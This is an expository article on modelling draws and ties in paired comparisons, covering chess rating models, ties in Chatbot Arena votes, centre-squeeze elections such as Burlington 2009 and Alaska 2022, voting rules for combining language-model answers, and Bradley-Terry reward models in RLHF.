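Edwards first set the strength ratio equal to the ratio of expected scores while also estimating the tie parameter. This method was seriously flawed because, in a constructed three-player tournament where everyone played the same number of games, it rated the player with 136 points as weaker than the player with 131. This never happens in Davidson's model. Edwards then split the procedure into two steps. The first step is Elo's hidden model, which estimates strengths with ν fixed at 2 and so counts a draw as one win and one loss out of two comparisons. The second step holds those strengths fixed and estimates the real tie parameter.

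Results between a single pair of players cannot settle the dispute. In the 3-2 example, Davidson's model and Edwards's final version both give a 20% chance of a win, 80% of a draw and 0% of a loss, exactly as observed. They differ only in how they measure the gap between the players. With three or more players, the models make different predictions. In Davidson's model, A's odds of a win against a loss when playing C equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. Edwards's model multiplies the ratios of expected scores instead. Edwards notes that data could in principle show which assumption is closer to the truth.

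The choice between the two models matters less for top predictions. Both set the probability of a draw at ν times the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, so a draw between equal opponents is the most likely result only if ν > 1. Edwards estimated ν at 0.48 from 132 games between leading chess players from 1821 to 1836, which implies that equal players drew about 19% of the time. At that value, a draw would never have been the top prediction in the chess of that period.

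### Stronger chess players draw more

In all these paired-comparison models, only the strength gap matters, so two equal beginners get the same forecast as two equal grandmasters. Glickman checked this against 19,453 games from international tournaments between 1995 and 2007, between players rated within 200 points of each other. For a given rating gap, draws were more common when the players' average rating was higher. There was a winner in 11,802 of the games, and the other 39% were draws, so a draw was the most common result unless White won nearly two thirds of the decisive games.

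Glickman's model lets the tie parameter vary with the average strength m of the two players:

ν = exp(β0 + β1 m)

If β1 is zero, this is Davidson's model. If β1 is positive, two strong players draw more often than two weak players with the same gap in strength. A similar term lets the advantage of playing White grow with the players' strength.

The main test used 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019, which attract players of very different abilities. The estimates were β0 = −0.471 and β1 = 0.120, with a 95% interval for β1 of 0.103 to 0.138. Strength 0 corresponds to a rating of 1500, and each unit of strength equals about 174 rating points. The table gives the resulting forecasts for two equal players, leaving out White's advantage.

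| Rating of both players | Tie parameter ν | Chance of a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.62 | 23.8% |
| 1847 | 0.79 | 28.4% |
| 2195 | 1.01 | 33.5% |
| 2542 | 1.28 | 39.1% |

Glickman's paper prints 48.9% for the case in the second row, where both players have a strength of 2. That calculation mistakenly leaves the players' strength out of part of the formula. The model's equation gives 28.4%, so strength does have an effect, but it is much more gradual than the printed figure implies.

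The tie parameter passes 1 at a rating of about 2180. For two players with the same rating, a draw becomes the most likely result only at about 2380, because White's advantage increases the chance of a White win, which the chance of a draw has to exceed.

The model with a varying tie parameter fitted much better than the alternatives. Glickman compared them using the deviance information criterion, which penalizes complexity (lower is better). Differences of more than 2 or 3 usually count as meaningful. The full model scored 43,821, compared with 44,553 when β1 was fixed at zero. The criterion seems to be noisy here, since a model with a constant advantage for White scored 130 points worse than one with no advantage, even though the estimates show a clear advantage. But a gap of more than 700 points is hard to attribute to noise, and the narrow interval for β1 also supports a varying tie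 parameter.

A single tie parameter fitted to such a mixed group of players will be close to the value for a typical game. If that value is below 1, the model cannot rank a draw first for any pair, even the strongest, for whom a draw is the most likely result. The remedy is to let the tie parameter vary by game, like the match-specific thresholds suggested for ordered models. This requires an input that predicts draws, such as the two players' average strength in chess.

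Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, apply a similar idea to comparisons of documents. A language model describes how two cover letters differ, and their statistical model includes a third outcome for when the description doesn't mention a feature, such as years of experience. One part of the statistical model gives the chance that the feature is mentioned, with a separate baseline for each feature, and another gives the chance that each letter wins on it. No mention can therefore be the most likely outcome for some features and never for others.

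### What a draw between two chatbots means

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a query, sees answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one of them or for a tie. Its leaderboard ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that the site's founders counted each tie as half a win for both models. The paper applies the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to ties instead. Ties are common enough on the site that their treatment matters, and *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were draws.

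The half-win rule assumes that a draw is evidence of equal ability. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on about 106,000 arena votes on text models, 24,000 on search systems and 30,000 on models that process images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings. One version of the test updated the ratings after every vote, and the other left them unchanged after a draw. Both versions included draws when scoring the predictions.

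Ignoring draws improved prediction accuracy by a relative average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (which also tracks how uncertain each rating is) and 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers developed for online games. These gains are small. On the search data, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no improvement, so the gain does not come from having fewer updates.

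Three of the four systems don't assign a probability to draws, so Tang and colleagues predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected scores were closer than a set margin. A wider margin produces more predicted draws. Ignoring draws improved predictions of wins and losses, and it also improved predictions of draws, whatever the margin.

To find out what produces draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were less common only among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, and by only 4% to 11%. If two models can both answer an easy question correctly, a draw gives little evidence of which is better at hard ones.

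Edwards's argument in the dispute with Glickman depends on draws indicating similar strength, which is plausible for a long chess match. In the arena, draws depend mostly on the query, so a rule that moves two ratings closer together after each draw adds noise.

Ties are also more common between related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between two versions of the same model, such as releases from different dates, 43% of those between different sizes of one generation, and 35% of those between unrelated models. Most of the difference remained when Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs with similar score gaps, so it is not mainly because related models tend to be closer in strength.

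At these rates, the estimate used for football gives a tie parameter of at least 1.57 for two versions of one model and at least 1.08 for unrelated models. Both are above 1, so a tie can be the most likely verdict in the arena, but how often it is depends heavily on the pair. At the 44% tie rate for two versions of one model, a tie is the most likely verdict unless one model wins more than 79% of the decisive votes. At the 35% rate for unrelated models, a tie is no longer the most likely verdict once one model wins more than 54% of them. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. If the two tied at the average rate for such pairs, a tie was still the most common verdict. For an unrelated pair with the same split, the most common verdict would have been a win for the stronger model, so a single tie parameter would get one of the two cases wrong.

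When voters did choose between related models, their votes were more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry scores imply. The log odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of a model and 1.26 times as large for two sizes. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters either see no difference or agree on which is better. A rating model therefore needs one adjustment for how often a pair ties and another for how one-sided the remaining votes are. The Rao-Kupper threshold cannot make these adjustments separately, because raising it also changes the odds of one model beating the other.

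Both studies are consistent with voters calling a tie when the two answers are alike. Easy and objective queries lead different models to the same answer, and related models write similarly whatever the query. Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs of models with more similar wording tied more often (a correlation of about 0.4).

Knowing the query could change the top prediction. If unrelated models tie on 35% of ordinary queries and ties are 1.37 times as likely on the easiest ones, they would tie on about 48% of the easiest queries. A tie would then be the most likely outcome unless one model won more than 92% of the decisive votes. This assumes that the effect Tang and colleagues measured across all pairs also holds for unrelated models.

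The improvement in average scores is again tiny. Bakshi and colleagues started from a model that already gives each chatbot its own tendency to tie, and added separate tie and decisiveness adjustments for each kind of relationship between chatbots. On votes held back from fitting, this lowered log loss by 0.00096 from about 1.05, and the tie adjustments alone achieved nearly all of that. Giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third would score 1.099, so even the better model predicts individual votes only slightly better than guessing. No chatbot's leaderboard rating changed by more than 8 Elo points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated chatbots.

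## Counting first choices: centre candidates and majority votes

Paired-comparison models start from head-to-head results, but most elections count first choices. A centre candidate can beat every rival head-to-head and still lose on first choices. The same conflict can arise when a program combines several models by counting their top predictions.

### A candidate who beats both rivals and finishes last

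Suppose three candidates stand on a line from left to right and each voter prefers the nearest one. The left candidate is nearest to 40% of voters, the centre candidate to 25% and the right candidate to 35%. Against the left candidate alone, the centre candidate also gets the votes of the right candidate's supporters and wins 60-40. Against the right candidate alone, the centre candidate wins 65-35. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other option head-to-head a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet.

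Plurality voting elects whoever has the most first choices, here the left candidate. In instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated and those ballots transfer to their next choice. Here the centre candidate is eliminated first, which is known as a centre squeeze, and the centre's voters decide between left and right.

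The Borda count gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second place. If the centre's voters split evenly over their second choice, the centre candidate gets 125 points per 100 voters, the left 92.5 and the right 82.5. The centre wins because it is the second choice of everyone who doesn't rank it first.

### The same formula as the draw

The centre's share of first choices has the same formula as the middle category of an ordered model. Let the candidates stand at positions l, m and r, and let G(x) be the share of voters to the left of x. Voters switch from the left candidate to the centre at the midpoint (l + m)/2, and from the centre to the right candidate at (m + r)/2, so

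centre's share = G((m + r)/2) − G((l + m)/2).

The centre candidate's share of first choices has the same form as the draw's probability in the ordered logit, F(c − μ) − F(−c − μ), with G in place of F and the two midpoints in place of the thresholds. The midpoints are (r − l)/2 apart wherever the centre candidate stands, so the centre candidate can shift the stretch of the line between them, but only the outer candidates can widen it, by moving apart. If voters' positions are normally distributed, the probit calculation for draws implies that the centre candidate can have the most first choices only if the outer candidates are more than 1.72 standard deviations apart.

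A centre candidate needs far fewer first choices to win the head-to-head contests. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, cite Duncan Black's median voter theorem, which implies that the Condorcet winner on a line is the median voter's favourite. The median voter's favourite is the centre candidate whenever neither outer candidate has a majority of first choices. If first choices split 49%, 2% and 49%, the centre candidate would win both contests 51-49. Likewise, in a football forecast of 40% win, 25% draw and 35% loss, the draw is the median result even though it is the least likely.

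Instant-runoff voting favours a centre candidate slightly more than plurality does, because the candidate only has to avoid last place in the first count. If the outer candidates' first choices stay in the ratio 40 to 35, the centre candidate needs 31.8% to survive that count. It would need 34.8% to lead, as the draw would in the 40/25/35 forecast.

### What a softmax model makes of the same votes

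A common model of vote choice gives each candidate a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Survey Statistics* (2026) points out that this implies **independence of irrelevant alternatives** (IIA), which means the ratio of two candidates' probabilities doesn't depend on who else is standing. The ratio is the exponential of the difference between their scores.

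Suppose an analyst fits such a model to the 40/25/35 first choices and has no information about the individual voters. The model keeps the ratio of centre to left at 25 to 40, so it predicts that the centre would get 38% against the left candidate. Against the right candidate, it predicts 25/(25 + 35), or 42%. The true figures are 60% and 65%. The predictions are too low because the model is wrong about where votes go when a candidate withdraws. If the right candidate withdraws, for example, it assigns only 38% of that candidate's voters to the centre, when all of them would go there.

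Under IIA, the candidate with the fewest first choices loses every head-to-head contest. A model that imposes IIA on the whole electorate therefore cannot represent a centre squeeze, even if it estimates first choices accurately.

In the textbook example, a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the operator then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The car should keep its 50% while the buses share the rest. But a softmax that still gives the car and the red bus equal probability, and treats the two buses alike, assigns each option a third.

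Alvarez and Nagler (1998), in *When Politics and Models Collide*, stress that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can hold for every voter without holding for the electorate. In their example, which has five voters and two parties, the Conservatives have 46% of the vote and the Liberals 54%. When a moderate right-wing party enters, the Conservatives' share of the two original parties' combined vote falls to 37%, although each voter's odds of choosing one of those parties over the other stay the same. The new party takes more votes from the Conservatives because most of the voters near it were Conservative.

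A softmax model can handle the centre squeeze if it includes voters' positions. For example, suppose the candidates are at −1, 0 and 1, with 40% of voters at −1, 25% at 0 and 35% at 1. Each candidate's score is −2 times the squared distance from the voter. First choices are 38% left, 29% centre and 33% right, but the centre wins head-to-head with 62% against the left and 66% against the right. Each voter's choice probabilities satisfy IIA, but voters on the left strongly prefer the centre to the right, so nearly all of them move to the centre if the left candidate withdraws.

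### A test on British and Dutch voters

Alvarez and Nagler tested the IIA assumption on survey data from 2,131 voters in the British election of 1987, when the Alliance was politically between the Conservatives and Labour. They compared a softmax model with a multinomial probit, in which the random parts of a voter's liking for two parties can be correlated. A positive correlation means that voters who like one party more than their recorded views suggest tend to like the other more than those views suggest too. The estimated correlations were about 0.3 for Labour and the Alliance and −0.4 for Labour and the Conservatives, and Alvarez and Nagler concluded with at least 99% confidence that IIA fails. In a survey of 901 Dutch voters in 1994, one of four estimated correlations, 0.54 between Labour and the Christian Democrats, was clearly different from zero.

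They then used both British models to forecast a contest without the Alliance. The softmax model gave the Conservatives 59.1% and the probit gave them 57.5%. Rescaling the softmax model's three-party shares, as IIA for the whole electorate would require, gives 60.5%. Information about the voters therefore lowered the forecast by 1.4 points, and the probit's correlations lowered it by another 1.6.

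These differences are small, but removing the centre party is a weak test of the assumption because its voters go to parties on both sides. Removing an outer party is a stronger test, since most of its voters should go to the centre.

The correlations are also weaker evidence about voters than the 99% suggests. Alvarez and Nagler explain that if a model leaves out abortion, its errors for two candidates who both support abortion rights will be correlated, even if every voter satisfies IIA. The test shows that the softmax model as specified is wrong, but the reason could be a missing variable.

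Dow and Endersby (2004) reply that IIA is neither relevant nor very restrictive in most applications, and that the data often identify the probit's parameters so weakly that its estimates can be misleading. This is a reasonable defence of softmax models for studying how people chose among the parties that stood, but it doesn't help a forecaster predicting a contest between fewer candidates.

### Burlington and Alaska

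Ranked ballots allow a direct check, because they record whom each voter would support if their favourite withdrew. In March 2009, Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant-runoff voting. RCVis' *2009 Burlington mayoral election* gives the Republican Kurt Wright 32.9% of first choices, the Progressive Bob Kiss 28.8% and the Democrat Andy Montroll 23.0%. When only these three remained, Wright had 3,294 ballots, Kiss 2,981 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss then beat Wright by 252 votes.

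But Montroll was the Condorcet winner. *The Failure of Instant Runoff Voting* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) reports that Montroll beat Kiss by 588 votes and Wright by 933 in head-to-head comparisons of the ballots. The count in *Instant Runoff Voting* (Gierzynski, 2024) differs by only a few votes. Plurality voting would have elected Wright, so three rules would have produced three different mayors from the same ballots.

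Among Wright's supporters, 1,510 ranked Montroll second and Kiss below both. If 371 of them had ranked Montroll first, the count would have eliminated Wright instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. The city repealed the system the following year.

The second case is the August 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, which *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) describes as the state's first ranked-choice election. The Democrat Mary Peltola had 40.2% of first choices, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 31.3% and 28.5%. The count eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) shows that, head to head, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 8,408 votes and Palin by 37,599.

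The table compares the centre candidate's results on the ballots with the results IIA implies from first choices among the last three candidates. The final column gives the share of the third candidate's supporters who preferred the centre candidate, counting only those who ranked at least one of the two candidates in the contest.

| Contest | Centre's vote implied by IIA | Centre's vote on the ballots | Third candidate's voters preferring the centre |
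|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll v Kiss | 46.1% | 53.9% | 75% |
| Montroll v Wright | 43.7% | 55.6% | 85% |
| Begich v Peltola | 41.5% | 52.5% | 90% |
| Begich v Palin | 47.7% | 61.4% | 91% |

IIA predicts the wrong winner in all four contests. It also implies that the percentages in the last column should equal those in the first. If voters were on a line, every percentage in the last column would be 100%. The actual figures are between 75% and 91%, and each is closer to 100% than to the IIA prediction.

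The Alaska ballots also show how much depends on the order of elimination. Graham-Squire and McCune consider what would have happened if 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had put Peltola first instead. Palin would have finished last, and the added support would have made Peltola lose to Begich in the final round, by 87,859 votes to 85,451.

### How often it happens

Such results are rare. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) concludes that the instant-runoff method almost always elects the Condorcet winner. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) puts the failure rate at 1.1% for the 419 American elections between 2004 and 2023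 that had a Condorcet winner.

In that last dataset, 228 of the 421 elections had a candidate with a majority of first choices. Such a candidate wins under either rule, so the method can't fail in those elections. Among the rest, the failure rate is about 2.4%.

McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, interpret two more elections from 2021 as centre squeezes, one for the city council in Moab, Utah, and one for mayor of Hunters Hill, Australia. They also simulated three-candidate elections to measure how often the instant-runoff method elects the weakest candidate, by various definitions. The rate was usually no more than 5%, but it reached 21% by one definition when the electorate was extremely polarised and many voters ranked only one candidate. Election records may understate the problem, because they don't include centrists who expected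 to be squeezed and never stood.

Simulations can also overstate how much instant-runoff voting disadvantages centre candidates. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz used answers to a large American survey to place voters on a line, drew four candidates at random from those voters and assumed that everyone ranked all four. Winners were much closer to the median voter under rules that elect the Condorcet winner than under instant-runoff voting, especially in polarised states. Most of the difference disappeared when McCune and colleagues allowed for incomplete ballots and other realistic behaviour.

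Incomplete ballots hurt the centre candidate, who depends on second choices. According to McCune and Wilson, the median share of voters ranking only one candidate is about 35% in American three-candidate elections without a runaway leader. If 35% of the outer candidates' voters ranked only one candidate in the 40/25/35 example, the centre candidate would beat the left candidate with 54% instead of 60%, and the right candidate with 59% instead of 65%. The centre candidate would lose to the left candidate only if more than 57% of the right candidate's voters ranked no one else.

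### Is weak first-choice support a fair reason to eliminate someone?

Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, defend electing the Condorcet winner partly on the principle that a compromise is better than victory for either of two hostile extremes. They also appeal to majority will, since a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to each rival.

*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) defends the instant-runoff result in Alaska on grounds of freedom of association. Together the two Republicans had 60% of first choices, and Palin led Begich among those voters by 58,973 to 53,810. Begich beats Palin head-to-head only because 47,407 of Peltola's supporters ranked him second. Freedom of association might imply that a party's voters are entitled to choose their own candidate, and that their opponents' second choices should not overrule them. In this case, however, that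 meant electing Peltola, although most voters with a preference between her and Begich preferred Begich.

Instant-runoff voting also guarantees that ranking a second choice cannot harm a voter's first choice, because the second choice counts only after the first is eliminated. No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can guarantee this.

Rankings don't record how strongly voters feel. A second choice may be almost as good as the first, or barely tolerable, and the difference can matter under rules that measure acceptability. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, estimated the outcome under two such rules. Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and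 the two with the highest totals go to a head-to-head. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that more than one candidate had a strong claim to the seat. We can tell from the ballots who wins each head-to-head, but whether that should decide the election is a question of values.

### Combining forecasts by vote or by mean

An ensemble combines several models' predictions. If it counts only their top predictions, an outcome that every model ranks second gets no votes, however many models there are. Averaging the models' probabilities uses more information, but the result can depend on the type of average. Suppose one forecaster gives left, middle and right probabilities of 65%, 30% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 30% and 65%.

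| Rule | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the top prediction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 100% | 27.3% | 45.4% | 27.3% |

Only the geometric mean puts the middle first, because a single figure of 5% greatly lowers the mean for each outer outcome. The left's mean is √(0.65 × 0.05) = 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the middle.

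For mirror-image forecasts like these, the arithmetic mean ranks the middle first only if both forecasters give it more than 1/3. The geometric mean ranks it first whenever its probability exceeds the square root of the product of the other two, which can happen at much lower values. If the forecasts were 89/10/1 and 1/10/89, the middle would come first under the geometric mean with 34.6%, although both forecasters gave it only 10%.

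Which mean is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them has studied the wrong match and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is correct. The true forecast is equally likely to be 65/30/5 or 5/30/65, so the middle outcome has a 30% chance either way.

If both forecasters have sound evidence, and their evidence is independent once the outcome is known, they should multiply their probabilities. When all three outcomes are equally common initially, this gives 21% for the left, 58% for the middle and 21% for the right. The middle comes out highest because one forecaster has good evidence against the right and the other has good evidence against the left. The geometric mean is a more cautious version of this calculation, so it is a poor remedy for a missing middle outcome when the forecasters disagree because of error or shared information.

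### Ranked votes over language-model answers

Developers often have a language model answer the same question several times and keep the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *Best-of-∞* (2025) treats each answer as a draw from the model's distribution of answers, so with unlimited draws the vote returns the most probable one. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, more draws make the first more likely to win, even if the second is correct. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes this failure, in which the vote amplifies an error although some responses are right.

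In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) asked language models to rank possible answers in each response. Their motivating example has four responses. Option A is first in two of them and last in the other two, while option B is first once and second three times. A majority vote chooses A, although B looks like the safer answer.

They tested instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and the mean reciprocal rank as ways of combining eight ranked responses. The mean reciprocal rank gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of questions, covering common sense, science, algebra, facts, dates and scrambled words.

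| Model | Majority vote | Instant-runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.0% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 87.3% |

Ranked voting helped the weaker models by several points but GPT-4 Turbo by no more than half a point. These models are old, and the small gain for the strongest suggests current models would benefit little on questions this easy.

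The gains probably don't come mainly from helping answers that every response ranks second. If they did, the Borda count should beat instant-runoff voting, which eliminates such answers just as it eliminated Montroll and Begich. But instant-runoff voting had the higher average for all ten models in the study. Ranked voting also produced fewer ties, which explains part of the improvement. The instructions may matter too. On the factual questions, Wang and colleagues' methods beat the ordinary majority vote even when each response listed only one answer, so there was no ranking to use.

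Kostina et al. (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, also found little difference between voting rules. They had four language models rank the human values expressed in ethnographic research material and combined the models three at a time. Majority voting and the Borda count improved on the average single model by nearly the same amount. When models mostly agree, or their mistakes are scattered, the same answer tends to win under either rule.

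Other methods add information that the votes don't contain. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents two rules that account for differences in the models' reliability and correlations between their answers. If three models make the same mistake because they learned it from similar data, their votes provide less evidence than three independent ones. Both rules consistently outperformed majority voting.

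Having an AI judge rank the answers can help more. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared selection rules on 81,390 stored sets of eight answers. Picking an answer at random was right 42.5% of the time, and majority voting 63.8%. Rules that combined the vote counts with the judge's ranking reached about 71% without generating any new answers. Many correct answers had been present but outnumbered. But the judge alone was not a safe replacement for the vote. On questions where most of the eight answers were correct, majority voting did better than the judge's first choice in 17.6% of cases and worse in 8.7%.

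## Reward models fitted to pairwise preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers often show an annotator two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

The usual reward model is a Bradley-Terry model in which a response's strength is e^r, where r is its score. The chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z is then F(r(y) − r(z)), where F is the same logistic curve as in the ordered logit. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. When annotators want different things, no set of scores fits them all, so training also determines how much weight each annotator's preferences get.

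### Why the scores follow the Borda order

A response's Borda score is its chance of being preferred to another response drawn at random. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data, the reward model ranks responses by Borda score if every pair is equally likely to be compared and the model can give each response any reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the underlying identity and traces it to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

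At the best fit, a small change in r(y) leaves the average loss unchanged. This requires the predicted win rate of y, averaged over its opponents z, to equal its actual average win rate:

Borda(y) = average over z of F(r(y) − r(z)).

If we count y as one of its own opponents, with a tie as the result, the right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

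Suppose the 40/25/35 electorate from the previous section compares three answers to a political question, and the centre's supporters split so that the left answer beats the right one 52-48.

| Answer | Against left | Against centre | Against right | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 60% | – | 65% | 62.5% | 0.34 |
| Left | – | 40% | 52% | 46% | −0.11 |
| Right | 48% | 35% | – | 41.5% | −0.23 |

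The model ranks the centre, the compromise candidate, first. From these scores, it predicts that the centre beats the left with 61% and the right with 64%, close to the true figures. The softmax fitted to the same people's first choices predicted 38% and 42%. Both models assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the reversal comes from the data. Only the pairwise choices show that the right's supporters prefer the centre to the left.

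Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that many people find acceptable over those that a narrower majority strongly supports. They also mention the classic criticism that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

### When a majority's first choice loses

The centre answer wins both of its head-to-head contests, so Borda and majority rule agree on it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two rules disagree. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the other colours 3-2. But red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons (2 against blue and 5 against green), while blue wins 6 and green wins 2. The reward model therefore puts red first. Its best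 fit implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this outcome counterintuitive. It is a failure if the aim is majority rule. But two of the five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so someone looking for a compromise could reasonably choose red.

Green's role is harder to defend. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 artificial comparisons from this population. Standard RLHF produced a model that nearly always answered red. When they removed green from the options, it nearly always answered blue, although nobody's opinion of red and blue had changed. Green helps red because red beats it 5-0, while blue beats it only 3-2.

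The result thus depends on how often green appears. If the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from a pool, red leads only when green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Green's share is a third when the pool has one copy of each colour, but it falls to a sixth when the pool has four versions of blue and one each of red and green, in which case blue leads.

This matters in practice because language models readily produce many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness. Chatbot leaderboards that use Bradley-Terry scores have the same weakness. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) moved models up by as many as 15 places by adding copies of other models.

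Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If blue's three supporters pretended to prefer green to red, blue would still have 6 wins, but green would have 5 and red 4.

In the 40/25/35 population, the centre answer still comes first whatever the mix of responses in the pool, because it does better against every opponent than the left or right answer does.

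### Sparse comparisons and shared features

Real preference data cover only a few of the possible pairs, and annotators may compare different responses with different alternatives, in which case the Borda result no longer applies. Suppose annotators in the colour example compare red with blue and blue with green, but never red with green, and blue wins 60% of the comparisons in each pair. The model can fit both figures exactly by putting blue first and giving red and green equal scores, even though all five people prefer red to green.

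A reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen, so it can't fit a separate score for each one. It calculates scores from features of the text, which can bring back the structural limit found in softmax classifiers. Suppose the only feature is political position, with left at −1, centre at 0 and right at 1, and the score is that position multiplied by a fitted weight. The centre's score is always halfway between the other two, so it can't come first whatever the annotators prefer. The best fit to the 40/25/35 population gives the left 0.06, the centre 0 and the right −0.06. This puts the centre second, although the same comparisons put it clearly first when each response had its own fitted score.

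The same is true of a weighted sum of many features, by the convex-hull argument, whenever the compromise's features are an average of other responses' features. Large reward models usually learn their features during training, so this arrangement is avoidable but still possible. Halpern and colleagues also describe a theorem showing that a linear reward model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

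### A compromise that the chatbot never writes

The Borda result applies only to the responses that annotators compare. If the chatbot never produces the centre answer, annotators choose between left and right, and left wins 52-48. The reward model may still give a centre answer a high score by generalising from other prompts, but the comparisons for this prompt don't ensure it.

A high score may not be enough either. RLHF usually penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of this training: the new probability of a response is proportional to

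original probability × e^(βr),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. A response with an original probability of zero stays at zero. Suppose the original chatbot gives the left answer 50% of the time, the centre 1% and the right 49%. With the fitted scores from the table, the centre rises to only 11% at β = 5, and it becomes the most likely answer only when β is above about 8.7.

If the three answers start out equally likely, the same training gives the centre 98.6% at β = 10. A modest lead in the scores can therefore make an answer almost certain. Halpern and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety "preference collapse". The collapse favours a compromise answer if the reward model ranks it first, but nearly eliminates it if it ranks a close second.

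### One score for groups that disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If these users are 80% of the annotators and the rest prefer answers that discuss the grant, answers that discuss it win only 20% of comparisons. Training then removes information that hardly bothers the majority but that the minority badly needs. A compromise answer would not fully solve this, because the best answer depends on who is asking, and the reward model has no information about that.

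Pairwise choices, like ranked ballots, don't record how strongly people feel. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Each response wins half the comparisons, so the data don't show which one is broadly acceptable and which is divisive. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each annotator instead of one are enough to tell them apart.

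Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two aims without being given any information about it. Penalising responses with wide ranges also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

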